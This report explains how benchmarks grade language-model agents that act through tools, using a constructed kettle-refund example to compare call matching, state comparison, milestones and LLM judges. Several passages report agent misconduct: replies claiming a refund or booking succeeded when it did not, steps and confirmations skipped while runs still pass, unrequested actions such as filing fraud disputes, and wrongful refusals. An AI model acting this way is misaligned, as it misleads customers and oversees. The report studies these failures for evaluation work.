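# Evaluating tool use by language-model agents: recording actions taken and actions omitted

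## What is evaluated when an agent acts through tools?

A language-model agent is a software system in which a large language model works on a task over several steps and acts on other software. Companies use agents to answer customers, change bookings, pay refunds and edit code. A reader can judge a chatbot from its text alone, but an agent also acts through databases, payment systems and outgoing mail, which the customer in the conversation does not see. It may also skip steps that its instructions require. A test can evaluate the agent's words, the changes it made or the steps it took, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the test evaluated.

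### Tool calls and the loop around them

A tool is a function in ordinary software that a developer makes available to the model. The developer supplies a name, a description of what the tool does and a schema listing its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide gives examples of tools that fetch the weather, retrieve account details or refund a lost order. A tool call is the part of the model's output that names one of these tools and fills in its arguments. A call to issue a refund might contain the name `issue_refund`, an order number, an amount and an identifier for that call.

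The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The application around the model reads the call, runs the matching code against the database or payment service, and sends back the result. After receiving the result, the model produces its next output, which may be another call, several calls at once, or a plain message.

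In Anthropic's design, the application repeats this cycle as long as each response carries a marker showing that the model stopped to use a tool. Any other marker ends the loop, usually because the model has given its final answer, but sometimes because the response reached its length limit or the model refused. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds the limits that a tester imposes from outside: a maximum number of steps, a timeout and a cap on cost. The reason the loop ended matters to anyone looking for skipped steps, because an agent that hit its step limit just before sending a notice leaves the same gap in the record as an agent that skipped the notice.

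An agent can also make a correct call that has no effect. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents in simulated business software, includes a returns task in which the first refund comes back with the status "processing". The agent has to check the order or the list of refunds later to find out whether the refund completed or failed. An agent that assumes the refund succeeded because it made the call may tell the customer that the refund went through when it didn't.

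Some calls only retrieve information (read actions) and others change a stored state (write actions). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The shop has seven write tools, including ones for cancelling an order, returning delivered items and changing an address, and eight other tools, most of which look things up. The distinction is not always clear. Handing a customer over to a human colleague changes nothing in the shop's database, and *τ-bench* lists it apart from the write tools. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), which tests newer models on the same benchmark, marks the hand-over as a write. It also treats the agent's messages to the user as a further kind of action, since a message can break a rule or mislead someone just as a database change can.

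Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the specification treats these labels only as hints. So a tester who needs to know whether a call changed anything has to compare the state before and after it.

### What surrounds the agent in a test

The prompts, the tools and the loop around a model make up its scaffold. A score measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions. The evaluation harness is the software that sets up each task, runs the agent, records what happens and applies the grader. Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", so "harness" alone is ambiguous in the literature. The grader, which turns a run into a score, can be a few lines of code that compare two databases, a human reader, or a language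 model with a written rubric, known as an LLM judge.

Customer-service tests also need a customer, which is usually another language model because the same task has to run many times. Yao and colleagues gave theirs instructions that the agent never sees. In one task, the simulated customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can have only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The simulated customer reads the agent's messages but not its tool calls. It ends the conversation with a stop marker, and grading then begins. In the benchmark's telecom tasks, which *J-tau* (2026) summarises, the customer also has tools and the agent must explain how to use them, so the customer, rather than the agent, may have to carry out a required step.

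The trajectory is everything that happens in one run, in order, including messages, tool calls, results and changes of state. The log is the harness's record of the trajectory. The log can leave out parts of the trajectory, although many authors use the two words interchangeably. For example, if the harness saves only tool calls, a customer's spoken "yes" will be missing from the log.

### Answer, outcome and process

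An agent's answer is what it says to the customer or to a colleague who takes over the case. The outcome is the state it leaves behind. The process is the steps it took and skipped, measured against the procedure that applied. Anthropic's sketch of a test for a refund agent has a grader for each: a rubric for empathy and clarity, a check that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and a list of tool calls that must appear. Many benchmarks report one number, which can hide that an agent did well on one of these and badly on another.

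An agent's final message can be clear and polite even when the outcome is bad. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked" when the database contains no reservation. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) found a similar problem when a real model with 14 billion parameters handled 60 simulated refund requests. The model stopped too early in 13 of them, ten times with the wrong outcome, and seven of the 13 ended with a reply that read as though the case were settled.

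An agent can produce the correct outcome and still give the user a wrong answer. Cao and colleagues describe a run in which the model Kimi-K2-Thinking moved a customer's trip to the following day. It booked the right flights, the database matched the expected state, and the benchmark gave the run full marks. But the agent had told the customer that the second flight left at 5 p.m., while the tool result listed 23:00. The process was also faulty, because the agent switched to a gift card without asking when the system rejected the customer's chosen refund method.

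An agent can follow the correct process and still give a bad answer. Mohammadi added one invented sentence to the final reply in scripted runs that followed the refund procedure exactly, such as a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription linked to the order, though no tool result mentioned a subscription. Because the runs included every step and refunded the right amount, checking only steps and amounts would not reveal the invented sentence.

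An agent can follow a careful process and still produce a bad outcome. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a case in which a user confirmed a change of address and then supplied the missing state and country. The agent kept asking for confirmation, and the change never reached the database. A strict process check would fail this run too, because the update was a required step. Process and outcome are easier to separate when the fault lies in the software. For example, an agent can complete every step in its procedure and call the refund tool correctly, but the customer gets no money because the payment fails afterwards.

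### A refund in six steps

The remaining combination, a good answer and a good outcome with a bad process, is the hardest to notice. Later sections also use the example below, which was constructed for this report.

An online shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery and pays refunds to the original card. Its written procedure for the agent has six steps: identify the customer, look up the order, check eligibility, get explicit confirmation, issue the refund, and send a notice. A customer writes to ask for a refund on a $60 kettle that arrived 12 days ago.

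| Step | Kind of action | Compliant run | Shortcut run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the customer | read | finds the account by email address | same |
| 2. Look up the order | read | retrieves the kettle, $60, delivered 12 days ago | same |
| 3. Check eligibility | read | gets the result "eligible, $60" | no call |
| 4. Obtain explicit confirmation | message and reply | proposes $60 to the original card; customer answers "yes" | no question |
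| 5. Issue the refund | write | pays $60 to the original card | same |
| 6. Send a notice | write | sends the refund notice by email | same |

Both runs end in the same database state: one refund of $60, the order marked as refunded, one notice in the outbox. The closing message can be the same in both, word for word. Steps 1 to 3 only read and step 4 is conversation, so steps 5 and 6 alone leave a mark on the stored state. (Had the shop built its eligibility tool to write an entry each time it runs, the two databases would differ, and a check of the final state could catch the omission.)

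Yao and colleagues' shop has a policy much like this one. The agent must authenticate the customer, check that the order's status is "delivered" before a return, list the details of the action and get the customer's explicit confirmation. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can still receive full marks if it breaks the policy by issuing a return without that confirmation.

Mohammadi's test desk shows how much the shortcut depends on luck. He removed the eligibility check from otherwise correct runs and had the agent refund the order total. The refund was still correct when the customer was owed the full price, but it was too large when a restocking fee applied. In the kettle case, the customer happened to be owed the full $60. If the kettle had arrived 40 days earlier, the same four calls would have paid money the shop did not owe.

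Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour in use, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the circumstances. This is their answer to the objection that only results count and that a tester should not prescribe the route. Their answer seems right for the eligibility check, which makes a difference only when an order fails it. Confirmation is different because its purpose is partly to let the customer decide before the money moves. An agent that skips it breaks the shop's rule, even if it guesses every customer's wishes correctly and the customers are content afterwards.

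The objection is stronger when the expectations are badly written, because a process check has the same flaws as the procedure it is based on. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking task in the successor to τ-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the evaluation as written, though Anthropic considered it better for the customer than the expected solution.

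Software can enforce some steps instead of leaving them to the model. In Yao and colleagues' simulated systems, a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error, but the airline's software does not block a cancellation that the policy forbids. Mohammadi deliberately let his refund tool issue refunds without verifying that eligibility had been checked, reasoning that a real payment interface would do the same. The kettle shop could move its check inside `issue_refund`, in line with OpenAI's advice to merge functions that always run in sequence. The shortcut run would then have one omission instead of two. The confirmation is harder to move because it happens in the conversation, so the refund tool would need reliable evidence that the customer had agreed.

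When the steps are left to the model, a process check finds only the omissions its author thought to list. Anthropic's sketch requires calls to verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation notice. The shortcut run contains all three. The sketch's rubric also covers whether the reply is based on the policy the agent looked up, which might expose the missing eligibility check. But neither the rubric nor the list of required calls covers whether the customer said yes.

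## How do benchmarks score tool use?

Most graders compare part of a run with a reference prepared in advance, such as a correct call, a list of calls, a final database or a set of key events. Others use a language model to score the whole run against a rubric. Depending on the grading method, the shortcut run in the kettle example, which skipped the eligibility check and the customer's confirmation, could get full marks, part marks or none.

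### Matching a single call

The simplest method gives a model a request and some function descriptions, then compares the call it writes with a correct one. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used benchmark built on this method. Its grader parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, which represents code without its spacing and punctuation, then compares the function's name and arguments with the accepted answers.

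*Live API-Bench* (2025) reuses BFCL's error script and lists its categories in the order the script checks them: output it cannot parse, a wrong number of calls, a malformed call, an invented function name, the wrong function, a missing required parameter, an unexpected parameter, and a wrong value or data type. The script records only the first error it finds, so a call with the wrong function and an extra parameter counts only as a wrong function.

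Call matching can detect an omission when one request needs several calls. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes an all-or-nothing syntax-tree grader, which fails the whole answer if one call is missing. Such omissions can be common. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares three models, each fine-tuned on different data, on BFCL requests that need several functions. The models made the wrong number of calls, usually too few, in 5.5%, 10% and 36% of the examples. The third model's weakness is easy to miss in its average over all BFCL categories, because a wrong count can occur only when a request needs several functions.

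The comparison covers only the calls in the accepted answer. If the request is to refund the kettle and the accepted answer is one `issue_refund` call for $60, the compliant run and the shortcut run both contain that call.

The method also fails valid calls whose arguments take an unexpected form. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) tested nine models on 200 BFCL requests and on versions that a language model had reworded without changing their meaning. All nine did worse on the reworded requests; Llama 3.1 70B, for example, fell from 96.5% to 82.5%. One original request asked about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the grader accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. The reworded request had "Miami,FL", the models filled in "Miami, FL", and the grader rejected it. Mismatched values accounted for 70–90% of the errors, so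 the paper attributes most of the failures to the grader. That is probably right, though a mismatched value can also be a real mistake.

A grader that compared meanings would accept "Miami, FL", but it would lose some of the reproducibility that is exact matching's main advantage. *Notation Matters* (2026) rates BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses because exact matching avoids the cost and variance of an LLM judge.

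BFCL now tests more than single calls. Version 4 adds web search, memory and format handling, according to *bfcl v4*, a documentation page for the EvalScope evaluation library. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four tool-calling benchmarks, explains that in BFCL's multi-turn tasks the grader also compares the state of a simulated system.

### Comparing the calls with a reference list

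For a task that needs a chain of calls, a benchmark can supply a list of the correct ones. A grader that treats the list as a set ignores their order. In *PluginEval* (2026), a request succeeds only if the model calls every required tool with correct arguments, and the benchmark counts missing tools separately from wrong arguments. It is less strict about extra actions, which are calls the task neither required nor allowed. When a request needs a tool, *PluginEval* lists a missing tool, a wrong argument and a failure of the judge as the grounds for failure. An agent that paid the kettle refund twice would therefore seem to pass.

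Some researchers give partial credit instead. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a "Tool F1" alongside task success. An F1 score is usually the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's calls that are on the list) and recall (the share of the list that the agent called). The kettle procedure has five tool calls, since the confirmation is a message. The shortcut run made four of them and no others, so its precision is 1, its recall is 4/5, and its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.89. The missing eligibility check lowers the score slightly, but the missing confirmation has no effect because the list includes only tool calls.

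A grader can also require the calls in order, which would catch an agent that sent the refund notice before paying the refund. But many tasks have several valid orders, so a strict order can fail a correct run. For *ComplexFuncBench* (2025), annotators removed unnecessary calls and recorded the shortest path, although a query may have several valid paths. If a grader requires the recorded path, an agent that looks up the kettle order a second time as a check before paying will fail.

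*Forethought* (2026) reports failures of this sort in BFCL v4. Three annotators reviewed failed multi-turn runs and found that some had reached the right state by another valid path, some differed only in formatting, and some included setup steps missing from the reference. They still counted an unrequested action with real side effects as an error. Their corrections call for some caution because the failed runs included those of the paper's own system and no outsider audited the new labels.

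Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers to use looser, outcome-based checks on complex tasks instead of enforcing a rigid sequence of tools, because the model may take an unexpected but correct path.

### Comparing final states

Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench so that the agent's route does not matter. Each of its 165 tasks comes with hidden instructions for the simulated customer, a list of the correct write actions and, where the customer has questions, the facts the agent must supply. The score, or reward, is a product:

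r = r_action × r_output

The first factor, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the correct write actions produce, and 0 otherwise. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required fact as an exact string, and 0 otherwise. The run fails if either factor is 0.

In the task with Mei Davis and her water bottle, the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. She has to choose, and she wants to know how much each option would save her. The agent passes if its only write action returns the bottle to her credit card and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". It may make any number of lookups, in any order.

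Such a comparison usually reveals a skipped write. For example, if the agent never calls the return tool, the order keeps its old status and r_action is 0. The comparison reveals a skipped read only if the agent then guesses wrongly and passes the wrong arguments to a later write. r_action does not cover the conversation, so it does not detect skipped confirmations or warnings.

The second factor can catch a missing message if the task's author required a string from it. Suppose the kettle shop wanted the agent to warn customers that refunds take five days. The task's author could require the string "five days", but an agent that wrote "5 days" would fail.

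An agent that issues a return without confirmation still earns full marks (r = 1), so Yao and colleagues write that r = 1 may be "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for success.

An agent can also complete a task correctly without meeting the condition. Vaghasiya and colleagues examined a run on τ²-Bench, the second version of the benchmark, in which the user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, the sum of $402 and $306. The grader required the string "1628", a total that wrongly included the cancelled reservations, so the run failed even though the database and all five expected actions were right.

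Even a skipped write can go undetected when the expected final database is the same as the initial one. In another run from the same audit, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool. The run passed because the database had not changed and nothing in the rubric explicitly required the return.

Yao and colleagues argue for comparing final database states because valid conversations vary. Two agents can ask different questions, make different lookups and still serve the customer equally well. Judging the conversations themselves would normally require people, who are slow and disagree. Yao and colleagues instead put the effort into writing the tasks, adjusting each customer's instructions until the policy and the customer's wishes allowed only one final database. An instruction that left out the payment method, for example,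 could lead to a different database in each run. They ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those with few or no successes. Once a task is sound, software can grade it quickly and objectively, which makes repeated runs practical.

The guarantee of a single correct database is a good reason to test what an agent changed, but it does not cover steps that leave the database unchanged, however carefully the tasks are written. τ³-Bench, the current version of Yao and colleagues' benchmark, corrects faulty expected actions in the older tasks and adds voice conversations and banking tasks. Success in the banking tasks still depends on correct updates to the database.

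### Checking for changes that nobody requested

A correct run makes the requested change and changes nothing else. Comparing whole databases tests both at once. AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) uses hand-written assertions about the final state. *ProST* (2025) describes AppWorld as 750 tasks in nine simulated apps, including versions of Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested these assertions by planting errors in correct runs of 48 tasks. Some edited runs reported success without writing anything, while others dropped a write or changed a value. The assertions rejected all 168 edited runs. Every planted omission was a missing write, so the result doesn't show whether the assertions catch skipped reads or questions.

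The assertions sometimes accepted extra writes. Abrich repeated the last write of each correct run. In 33 of the 48 tasks, the repeat added no counted write to the database, and in nine the assertions rejected it. In the other six, it created a real duplicate and the run still passed. In three of those six, the agent has to request money from coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. A second request to the same coworker passed because the assertions match requests to people but don't count the requests. An added assertion on the number of new records rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs. Abrich chose the edits after reading the assertions' source code, so the experiment cannot measure how common such gaps are.

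A benchmark may record an unrequested action but lose the record before grading. WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in business software, uses a script in the web page to record when an agent changes a form field outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the record. When Abrich called the grader once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which the agent had filled in an unrequested field.

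Abrich suggests that one comparison of the whole final state could replace many separate assertions. The benchmark would then need to allow for timestamps and for tasks with several valid end states. BFCL v4 shows the risk of strict comparison. In one set of 50 multi-turn tasks, the grader marked 25 runs as failures and labelled 20 of them state mismatches. When Vaghasiya and colleagues read traces with this label, they found real omissions, but also differences in punctuation and in fields irrelevant to the task.

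### Milestones and minefields

A grader can also look for key events during the run, which brings some reads and messages into the score. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, call the events that must happen milestones and those that must not happen minefields. In one of their tasks, a user wants to send a text message from a phone whose cellular service is off. It has four milestones:

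1. The settings database shows cellular service switched on.
2. The agent calls `search_contacts` with the right arguments, before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent calls `send_message` with the right arguments, after both.
4. The message database then contains a message to the right number with roughly the expected text.

The milestones form a directed graph that fixes only the orders that matter. For each milestone, the grader rates from 0 to 1 how closely a turn in the run resembles it. It then searches for the permitted matching of turns to milestones with the highest average similarity, score_M+. With score_M− as the equivalent score for minefields, the final score is

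score = score_M+ × I(score_M− = 0)

where I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. One minefield therefore cancels all the credit. Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for tasks the agent cannot complete with the tools it has.

Milestones can cover a skipped read, as the contact search shows, and a missing confirmation if the author lists one. If the kettle shop made each of its six steps a milestone, the shortcut run would match four of them and score about 0.67. Some researchers convert the score back into a pass or a fail. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows an earlier protocol in counting any score above 0.55 as a success. The shortcut run would pass under that rule, even with two of the six steps missing.

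Milestones are a poor measure of extra actions. Lu and colleagues leave efficiency out of the score and track the number of turns separately, so an unwanted change lowers the score only if it spoils a milestone or triggers a minefield. An audit by Sun (2026), which Abrich summarises, is consistent with this. Sun altered correct final states in τ²-Bench, ToolSandbox and AppWorld and reran the official graders. The graders rejected 100 of the 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all collateral changes in ToolSandbox.

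A milestone can also lower the score of a correct run. If the user had typed the phone number into the chat, an agent that skipped the contact search would have lost marks for omitting an unnecessary step. To limit such errors, one expert wrote the scenarios and another played the agent to test the milestones.

ToolSandbox differs from τ-bench in that it can give credit for intermediate steps. Lu and colleagues describe τ-bench as requiring one predetermined sequence of actions, but the reward Yao and colleagues define lets the agent choose what it reads and how it converses with the user.

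### Whether each call could run

In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure how far a run gets before the agent makes a call that cannot work. A call is executable if the tool exists, the arguments fit the tool's schema, the values the call refers to are available, and its explicit preconditions hold in the current state. A prefix, meaning the first k calls of a run, is executable if every call in it is. Software checks this by replaying the calls, without a reference path or an LLM judge.

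For a run of T calls, the first-error depth (FED) is the position of the first call that fails, or T + 1 if none fails. The fraction of the run before the first failure is (FED − 1)/T. The trajectory executability rate is the share of runs with no failed calls.

In their example, an agent has to delete a contact. It first passes the contact's phone number where the tool expects the stored identifier, and the tool rejects the call. The agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the contact. The run has three calls and a first-error depth of 1, so the fraction is 0 even though the task succeeded.

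Rezaeian and colleagues tested four agent designs with three models on tasks from BFCL v3, ToolSandbox and τ³-Bench, 6,768 runs in all. With GPT-5.4 on 200 BFCL tasks, final success and executability ranked the designs differently:

| Agent design | Runs with no failed call | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Acts step by step | 69% | 61% |
| Writes a plan but need not follow it | 78% | 78% |
| Follows a plan that nothing has checked | 47% | 94% |
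| Follows a plan that a verifier checked first | 94% | 94% |

An outcome check cannot separate the last two designs. The relation between the columns is exact. If q is the share of runs without a failed call, s the success rate among those runs and r the success rate among the rest, then

P(success) = q·s + (1 − q)·r

Llama 4 Maverick, working from unchecked plans, succeeded in 148 of 200 runs (74%). Only 10 runs had no failed call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 (73%) succeeded, so 93% of the successes came after a failed call. Checking the plan first did not consistently help on τ³-Bench, possibly because new information from the user made advance plans outdated.

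A failed call may be harmless, and sometimes it gives the agent information. Lu and colleagues designed their phone task so that the agent discovers a missing service by trying to send a message and getting an error. Under prefix executability, that attempt counts as the point where the run failed.

Executability detects an omission only if the missing step makes a later call fail. The kettle shop's refund tool does not require an eligibility check or a confirmation, so all four calls in the shortcut run are executable and the run gets a perfect score. An agent that looked up the customer and then stopped would also get a perfect score. Rezaeian and colleagues therefore recommend reporting executability alongside final success.

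### A language model as judge

An LLM judge can read the conversation as well as the calls, and it can accept a valid path that nobody foresaw. It is also the most natural way to check whether a customer's "yes, I think so" counts as explicit confirmation. But the judge must be told which steps the procedure required. If the rubric covers only whether the customer received the right refund and a notice, a run that skipped required steps can still pass.

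In LiveMCPBench, one of the benchmarks Vaghasiya and colleagues audited, a required step can drop out of the rubric. By default, a language model derives key points from the task text, and another model call grades the trajectory and final response against them. The scorer uses the human-written steps for each task only if the key-point stage fails. Because the model writes new key points every time, a skipped step may count against the agent in one evaluation and not in the next. An unusually strict set of points can also fail a valid run.

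Some LLM judges look only at the final answer, not at the tool calls. Vaghasiya and colleagues also found judges that marked tasks as complete when the record did not support this.

Their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, uses both code and an LLM judge. Code first checks every outcome that it can test in the stored state, and one failed requirement fails the task. The judge then assesses qualities such as whether the agent followed policy and whether its confirmations were adequate, but it cannot overrule the code. In the kettle shop, code would verify the refund and the notice, but detecting that the agent never asked the customer to confirm would depend on the judge, whose verdict can change from one reading to the next.

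## When is not acting a failure?

A process check compares a run with a list of required steps, so someone has to decide which steps are required. The agent that refunds the kettle also doesn't offer a discount, check the warehouse or phone the customer, but these aren't omissions because they weren't required.

### Where a requirement comes from

The most obvious source of a duty to act is a written procedure, such as the kettle shop's requirement that its agent check eligibility. The customer's request can add a duty that the procedure lacks, such as sending the notice to a second email address. A tool can add one too. If `issue_refund` needs an order number, the agent has to find that number first, even if the procedure doesn't include that step. The agent can also create a duty itself by writing "I'll ask the courier and let you know". The customer can then fairly expect a reply, and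 nobody could have listed that step before the conversation began.

These sources can conflict. For example, a customer may ask for the money to go on a friend's card when the shop's procedure forbids it. The agent then has no duty to make that payment, but it still has a duty to answer the customer.

Many steps are required only under certain conditions. In the kettle shop, payment is required if the order is eligible and the customer has said yes, and the notice is required if the payment went through. *ContractEval* (2026) therefore defines conformance relative to a particular query. The grader works out which obligations a written procedure imposes for that query, then compares them with what the agent did.

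*SOPBench* (2025) builds test cases by switching such conditions on and off. In its example, an agent must book a driving test if the applicant is old enough, is eligible for the test and has asked for a valid time slot, but booking is an error if any of these conditions fails. The benchmark evaluates both whether the agent decided correctly and whether it verified the conditions in the prescribed order, so a refusal that is correct by luck doesn't make up for skipped checks.

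An agent can also misjudge a condition. Suppose it misreads the delivery date, concludes that the kettle arrived 40 days ago and refuses the refund. The refund was still due. *SIGIL* (2026), which turns agents' written instructions into executable workflows, applies this rule in its grading: taking the wrong branch does not cancel an obligation that applied. The grader has to settle the condition from the facts of the case and ignore what the agent concluded. (If the order system itself had returned the wrong date, the agent would have declined reasonably on the evidence it had, and the fault would lie with the software.)

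A duty to act can lapse during a run. In *NAQD Env* (2026), models reassess a set of prepared actions as new events arrive. Each action depends on facts, on permissions and on the absence of impediments such as a safety constraint. When a source no longer holds, neither do the facts derived from it. In the kettle shop, this happens when a customer says yes and then writes "actually, I'll keep it". Paying the refund after that message would be an error, even though it was due a minute earlier.

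A step is an omitted action if it was due, the agent could have taken it, and the agent did not attempt it in time. Timing matters because some steps serve no purpose if taken late. For example, an agent that asks for confirmation only after transferring money has still omitted the confirmation.

### Seven outcomes for a single step

| Outcome | Example from the kettle shop | Omitted action? |
|---|---|---|
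| Required and done | The order is eligible, the customer says yes, and the agent pays $60. | No |
| Required and silently skipped | The agent pays without running the eligibility check and doesn't mention it. | Yes |
| Attempted and failed | The agent calls the refund tool, and the payment service returns an error. | No |
| Blocked by a missing tool or permission | The agent may not refund more than $50, so it hands the case to a colleague. | No |
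| Not due | The customer asks when the refund window closes and decides to keep the kettle. | No |
| Rightly declined | The kettle arrived 40 days ago, and the agent refuses the refund. | No |
| Wrongly declined | The kettle arrived 12 days ago, and the agent says the window has closed. | Yes |

These labels apply to individual steps, so one run can contain several of them. An agent that refuses a refund on the 40-day-old kettle without looking up the order has rightly declined the payment, but it has also skipped the lookup.

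When a payment fails or a permission is missing, the agent usually has a new duty to try again, tell the customer or pass the case on. If it does none of these, it has omitted a required action, even though the missing refund was not its fault.

The final database does not reliably distinguish these cases. If it contains no refund, that may be because the payment failed, the agent lacked permission, no refund was due, or the agent refused it, rightly or wrongly.

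An agent can hold back from acting in several ways. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) separates six decisions: act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm and recover. Each has a typical failure. For example, an agent that asks too readily requests an order number it could have looked up, one that refuses too readily turns away customers with valid claims, and one that fails to stop repeats itself.

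### Forbidden actions taken and allowed actions refused

The difference between these two errors affects how a developer can fix them. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on five benchmarks and located the first step that went wrong in each. In the airline tasks, broken business rules accounted for 21% of GPT-4.1's failures, 42% of GPT-4.1 mini's and 50% of o3's. The models most often had trouble with the airline's policy on changing reservations, which depends on the time of purchase, the cabin and the customer's membership.

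Song and colleagues found two kinds of rule failure. In an "invalid action", the agent does something the rules forbid, such as changing a reservation that no one may change. In a "lack of correct action", the agent wrongly concludes that a valid action is forbidden and, for example, tells a customer that an eligible ticket cannot be upgraded.

A guardrail inside a tool can reject an invalid action, but when an agent wrongly refuses to act, it makes no call for the guardrail to check. To address wrong refusals, Song and colleagues changed the lookup tools so that retrieving a reservation also returned a note on whether the customer could change it. The evidence for these remedies is thin. In 30 airline tasks with GPT-4.1, rule violations caused three failures both before and after the changes, although other kinds of failure became rarer.

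### Tasks the agent cannot complete

Sometimes no available tool can do what the user wants, and the right response is to make no call. Patil and colleagues test for this in their Berkeley leaderboard, BFCL. Version 4 has 240 "irrelevance" prompts and another 884 in its "live" set. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a model should not call any tool in response to these prompts. EvalScope's list of BFCL subsets also includes longer conversations with a missing function or parameter.

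In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made ordinary tasks infeasible by removing tools. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solve tasks from four benchmarks, then deleted the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks. Two annotators checked 283 of them and confirmed that in 94.7% of those, no remaining tool could replace the deleted ones.

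Nine models then had to judge whether each task was feasible and answer with a stop signal if it wasn't. The share of tasks on which they wrongly continued ranged from 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B). The tasks derived from τ-bench were especially hard for some models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 99.1% of them. Splitting the work between a planning model and an executing model reduced the rate to as low as 2.6%. However, the rate doesn't measure whether such pairs also give up on tasks they could finish.

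Cheng and colleagues also report "false positives", in which a model appeared to complete an infeasible task correctly. They read 100 of these by hand, and in 91 the model had given a final answer without calling any required tool. They suggest that the models may have memorised answers from public benchmarks during training.

That explanation is plausible but not established. The annotators judged whether another tool could do the job, so a sum that a model can do without tools would still count as infeasible. The counts are also puzzling, because for each model and benchmark, the number of supposedly correct completions equals the number of tasks on which the model wrongly continued. GPT-5.5, for example, wrongly continued on 23.8% of the 445 BFCL tasks, or 106, and is also credited with 106 correct completions. The 100 cases may therefore come from all wrong continuations, whether or not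 the answers were correct. An answer can look complete even when the agent has not used the tool that the task required. In the kettle shop, an agent without a refund tool might tell the customer that the refund is on its way.

Even an explicit refusal from a tool may not stop an agent. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on questions that the available documents could not answer. When the search tool refused these questions, the average abstention rate of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 24.4% to 83.7%. For the newer and stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, it rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. An instruction in the prompt worked better on these two, raising their rate to 17.3%. A more capable agent will not necessarily respect a blocked tool, so testers have to check this directly.

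### Extra actions nobody requested

An agent can also complete every required step correctly and then take further actions that nobody requested. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026), which introduces the banking tasks in the τ-bench family, reports that many models do this, adding actions that seem helpful but that the user has not permitted. For example, an agent that is supposed to order a replacement card also files a fraud dispute, even though the customer may not have alleged any fraud. Sierra gives no rate for this behaviour.

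Extra lookups are less visible because they change nothing, but they can expose private data. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the tools an agent called with the smallest set sufficient for the request. For instance, a user who asks for a bank balance needs one lookup and no transaction history. The benchmark has 720 requests in eight areas, including banking and healthcare, with six tools in each area. All seven models called more tools than needed, and the ratio of tools called to tools needed ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The ratio was close to 1 for precise requests and about 2.7 for vague ones.

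The minimal set is based on the user's literal words, so it may be too strict. Human annotators rated 340 of the extra calls and found 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. The unwanted share was 93.3% for precise requests and 63.9% for vague ones. If a customer asks vaguely about "my kettle order", fetching the delivery date along with the price may well make a follow-up message unnecessary.

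Zhang and colleagues explain the excess as a response to unequal costs. Let θ be the probability that a tool is needed, c_o the cost of omitting a needed call and c_e the cost of making an extra one. Calling the tool has an expected cost of (1 − θ)c_e, and not calling it has an expected cost of θc_o. Calling is the cheaper choice when

θ > c_e / (c_e + c_o)

If an omission is nine times as bad as an extra call, the threshold is 0.1, so an agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. This model fits the finding that vague requests lead to more extra calls, because a vague request makes more tools look possibly relevant. But Zhang and colleagues present the model as an interpretation and do not claim that language models compute such a threshold.

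The ratio alone can mislead, because an agent that skips the kettle's eligibility check and reads the customer's purchase history instead has still called the right number of tools. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio partly because it made the fewest required calls. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the share of the minimal set that the agent called.

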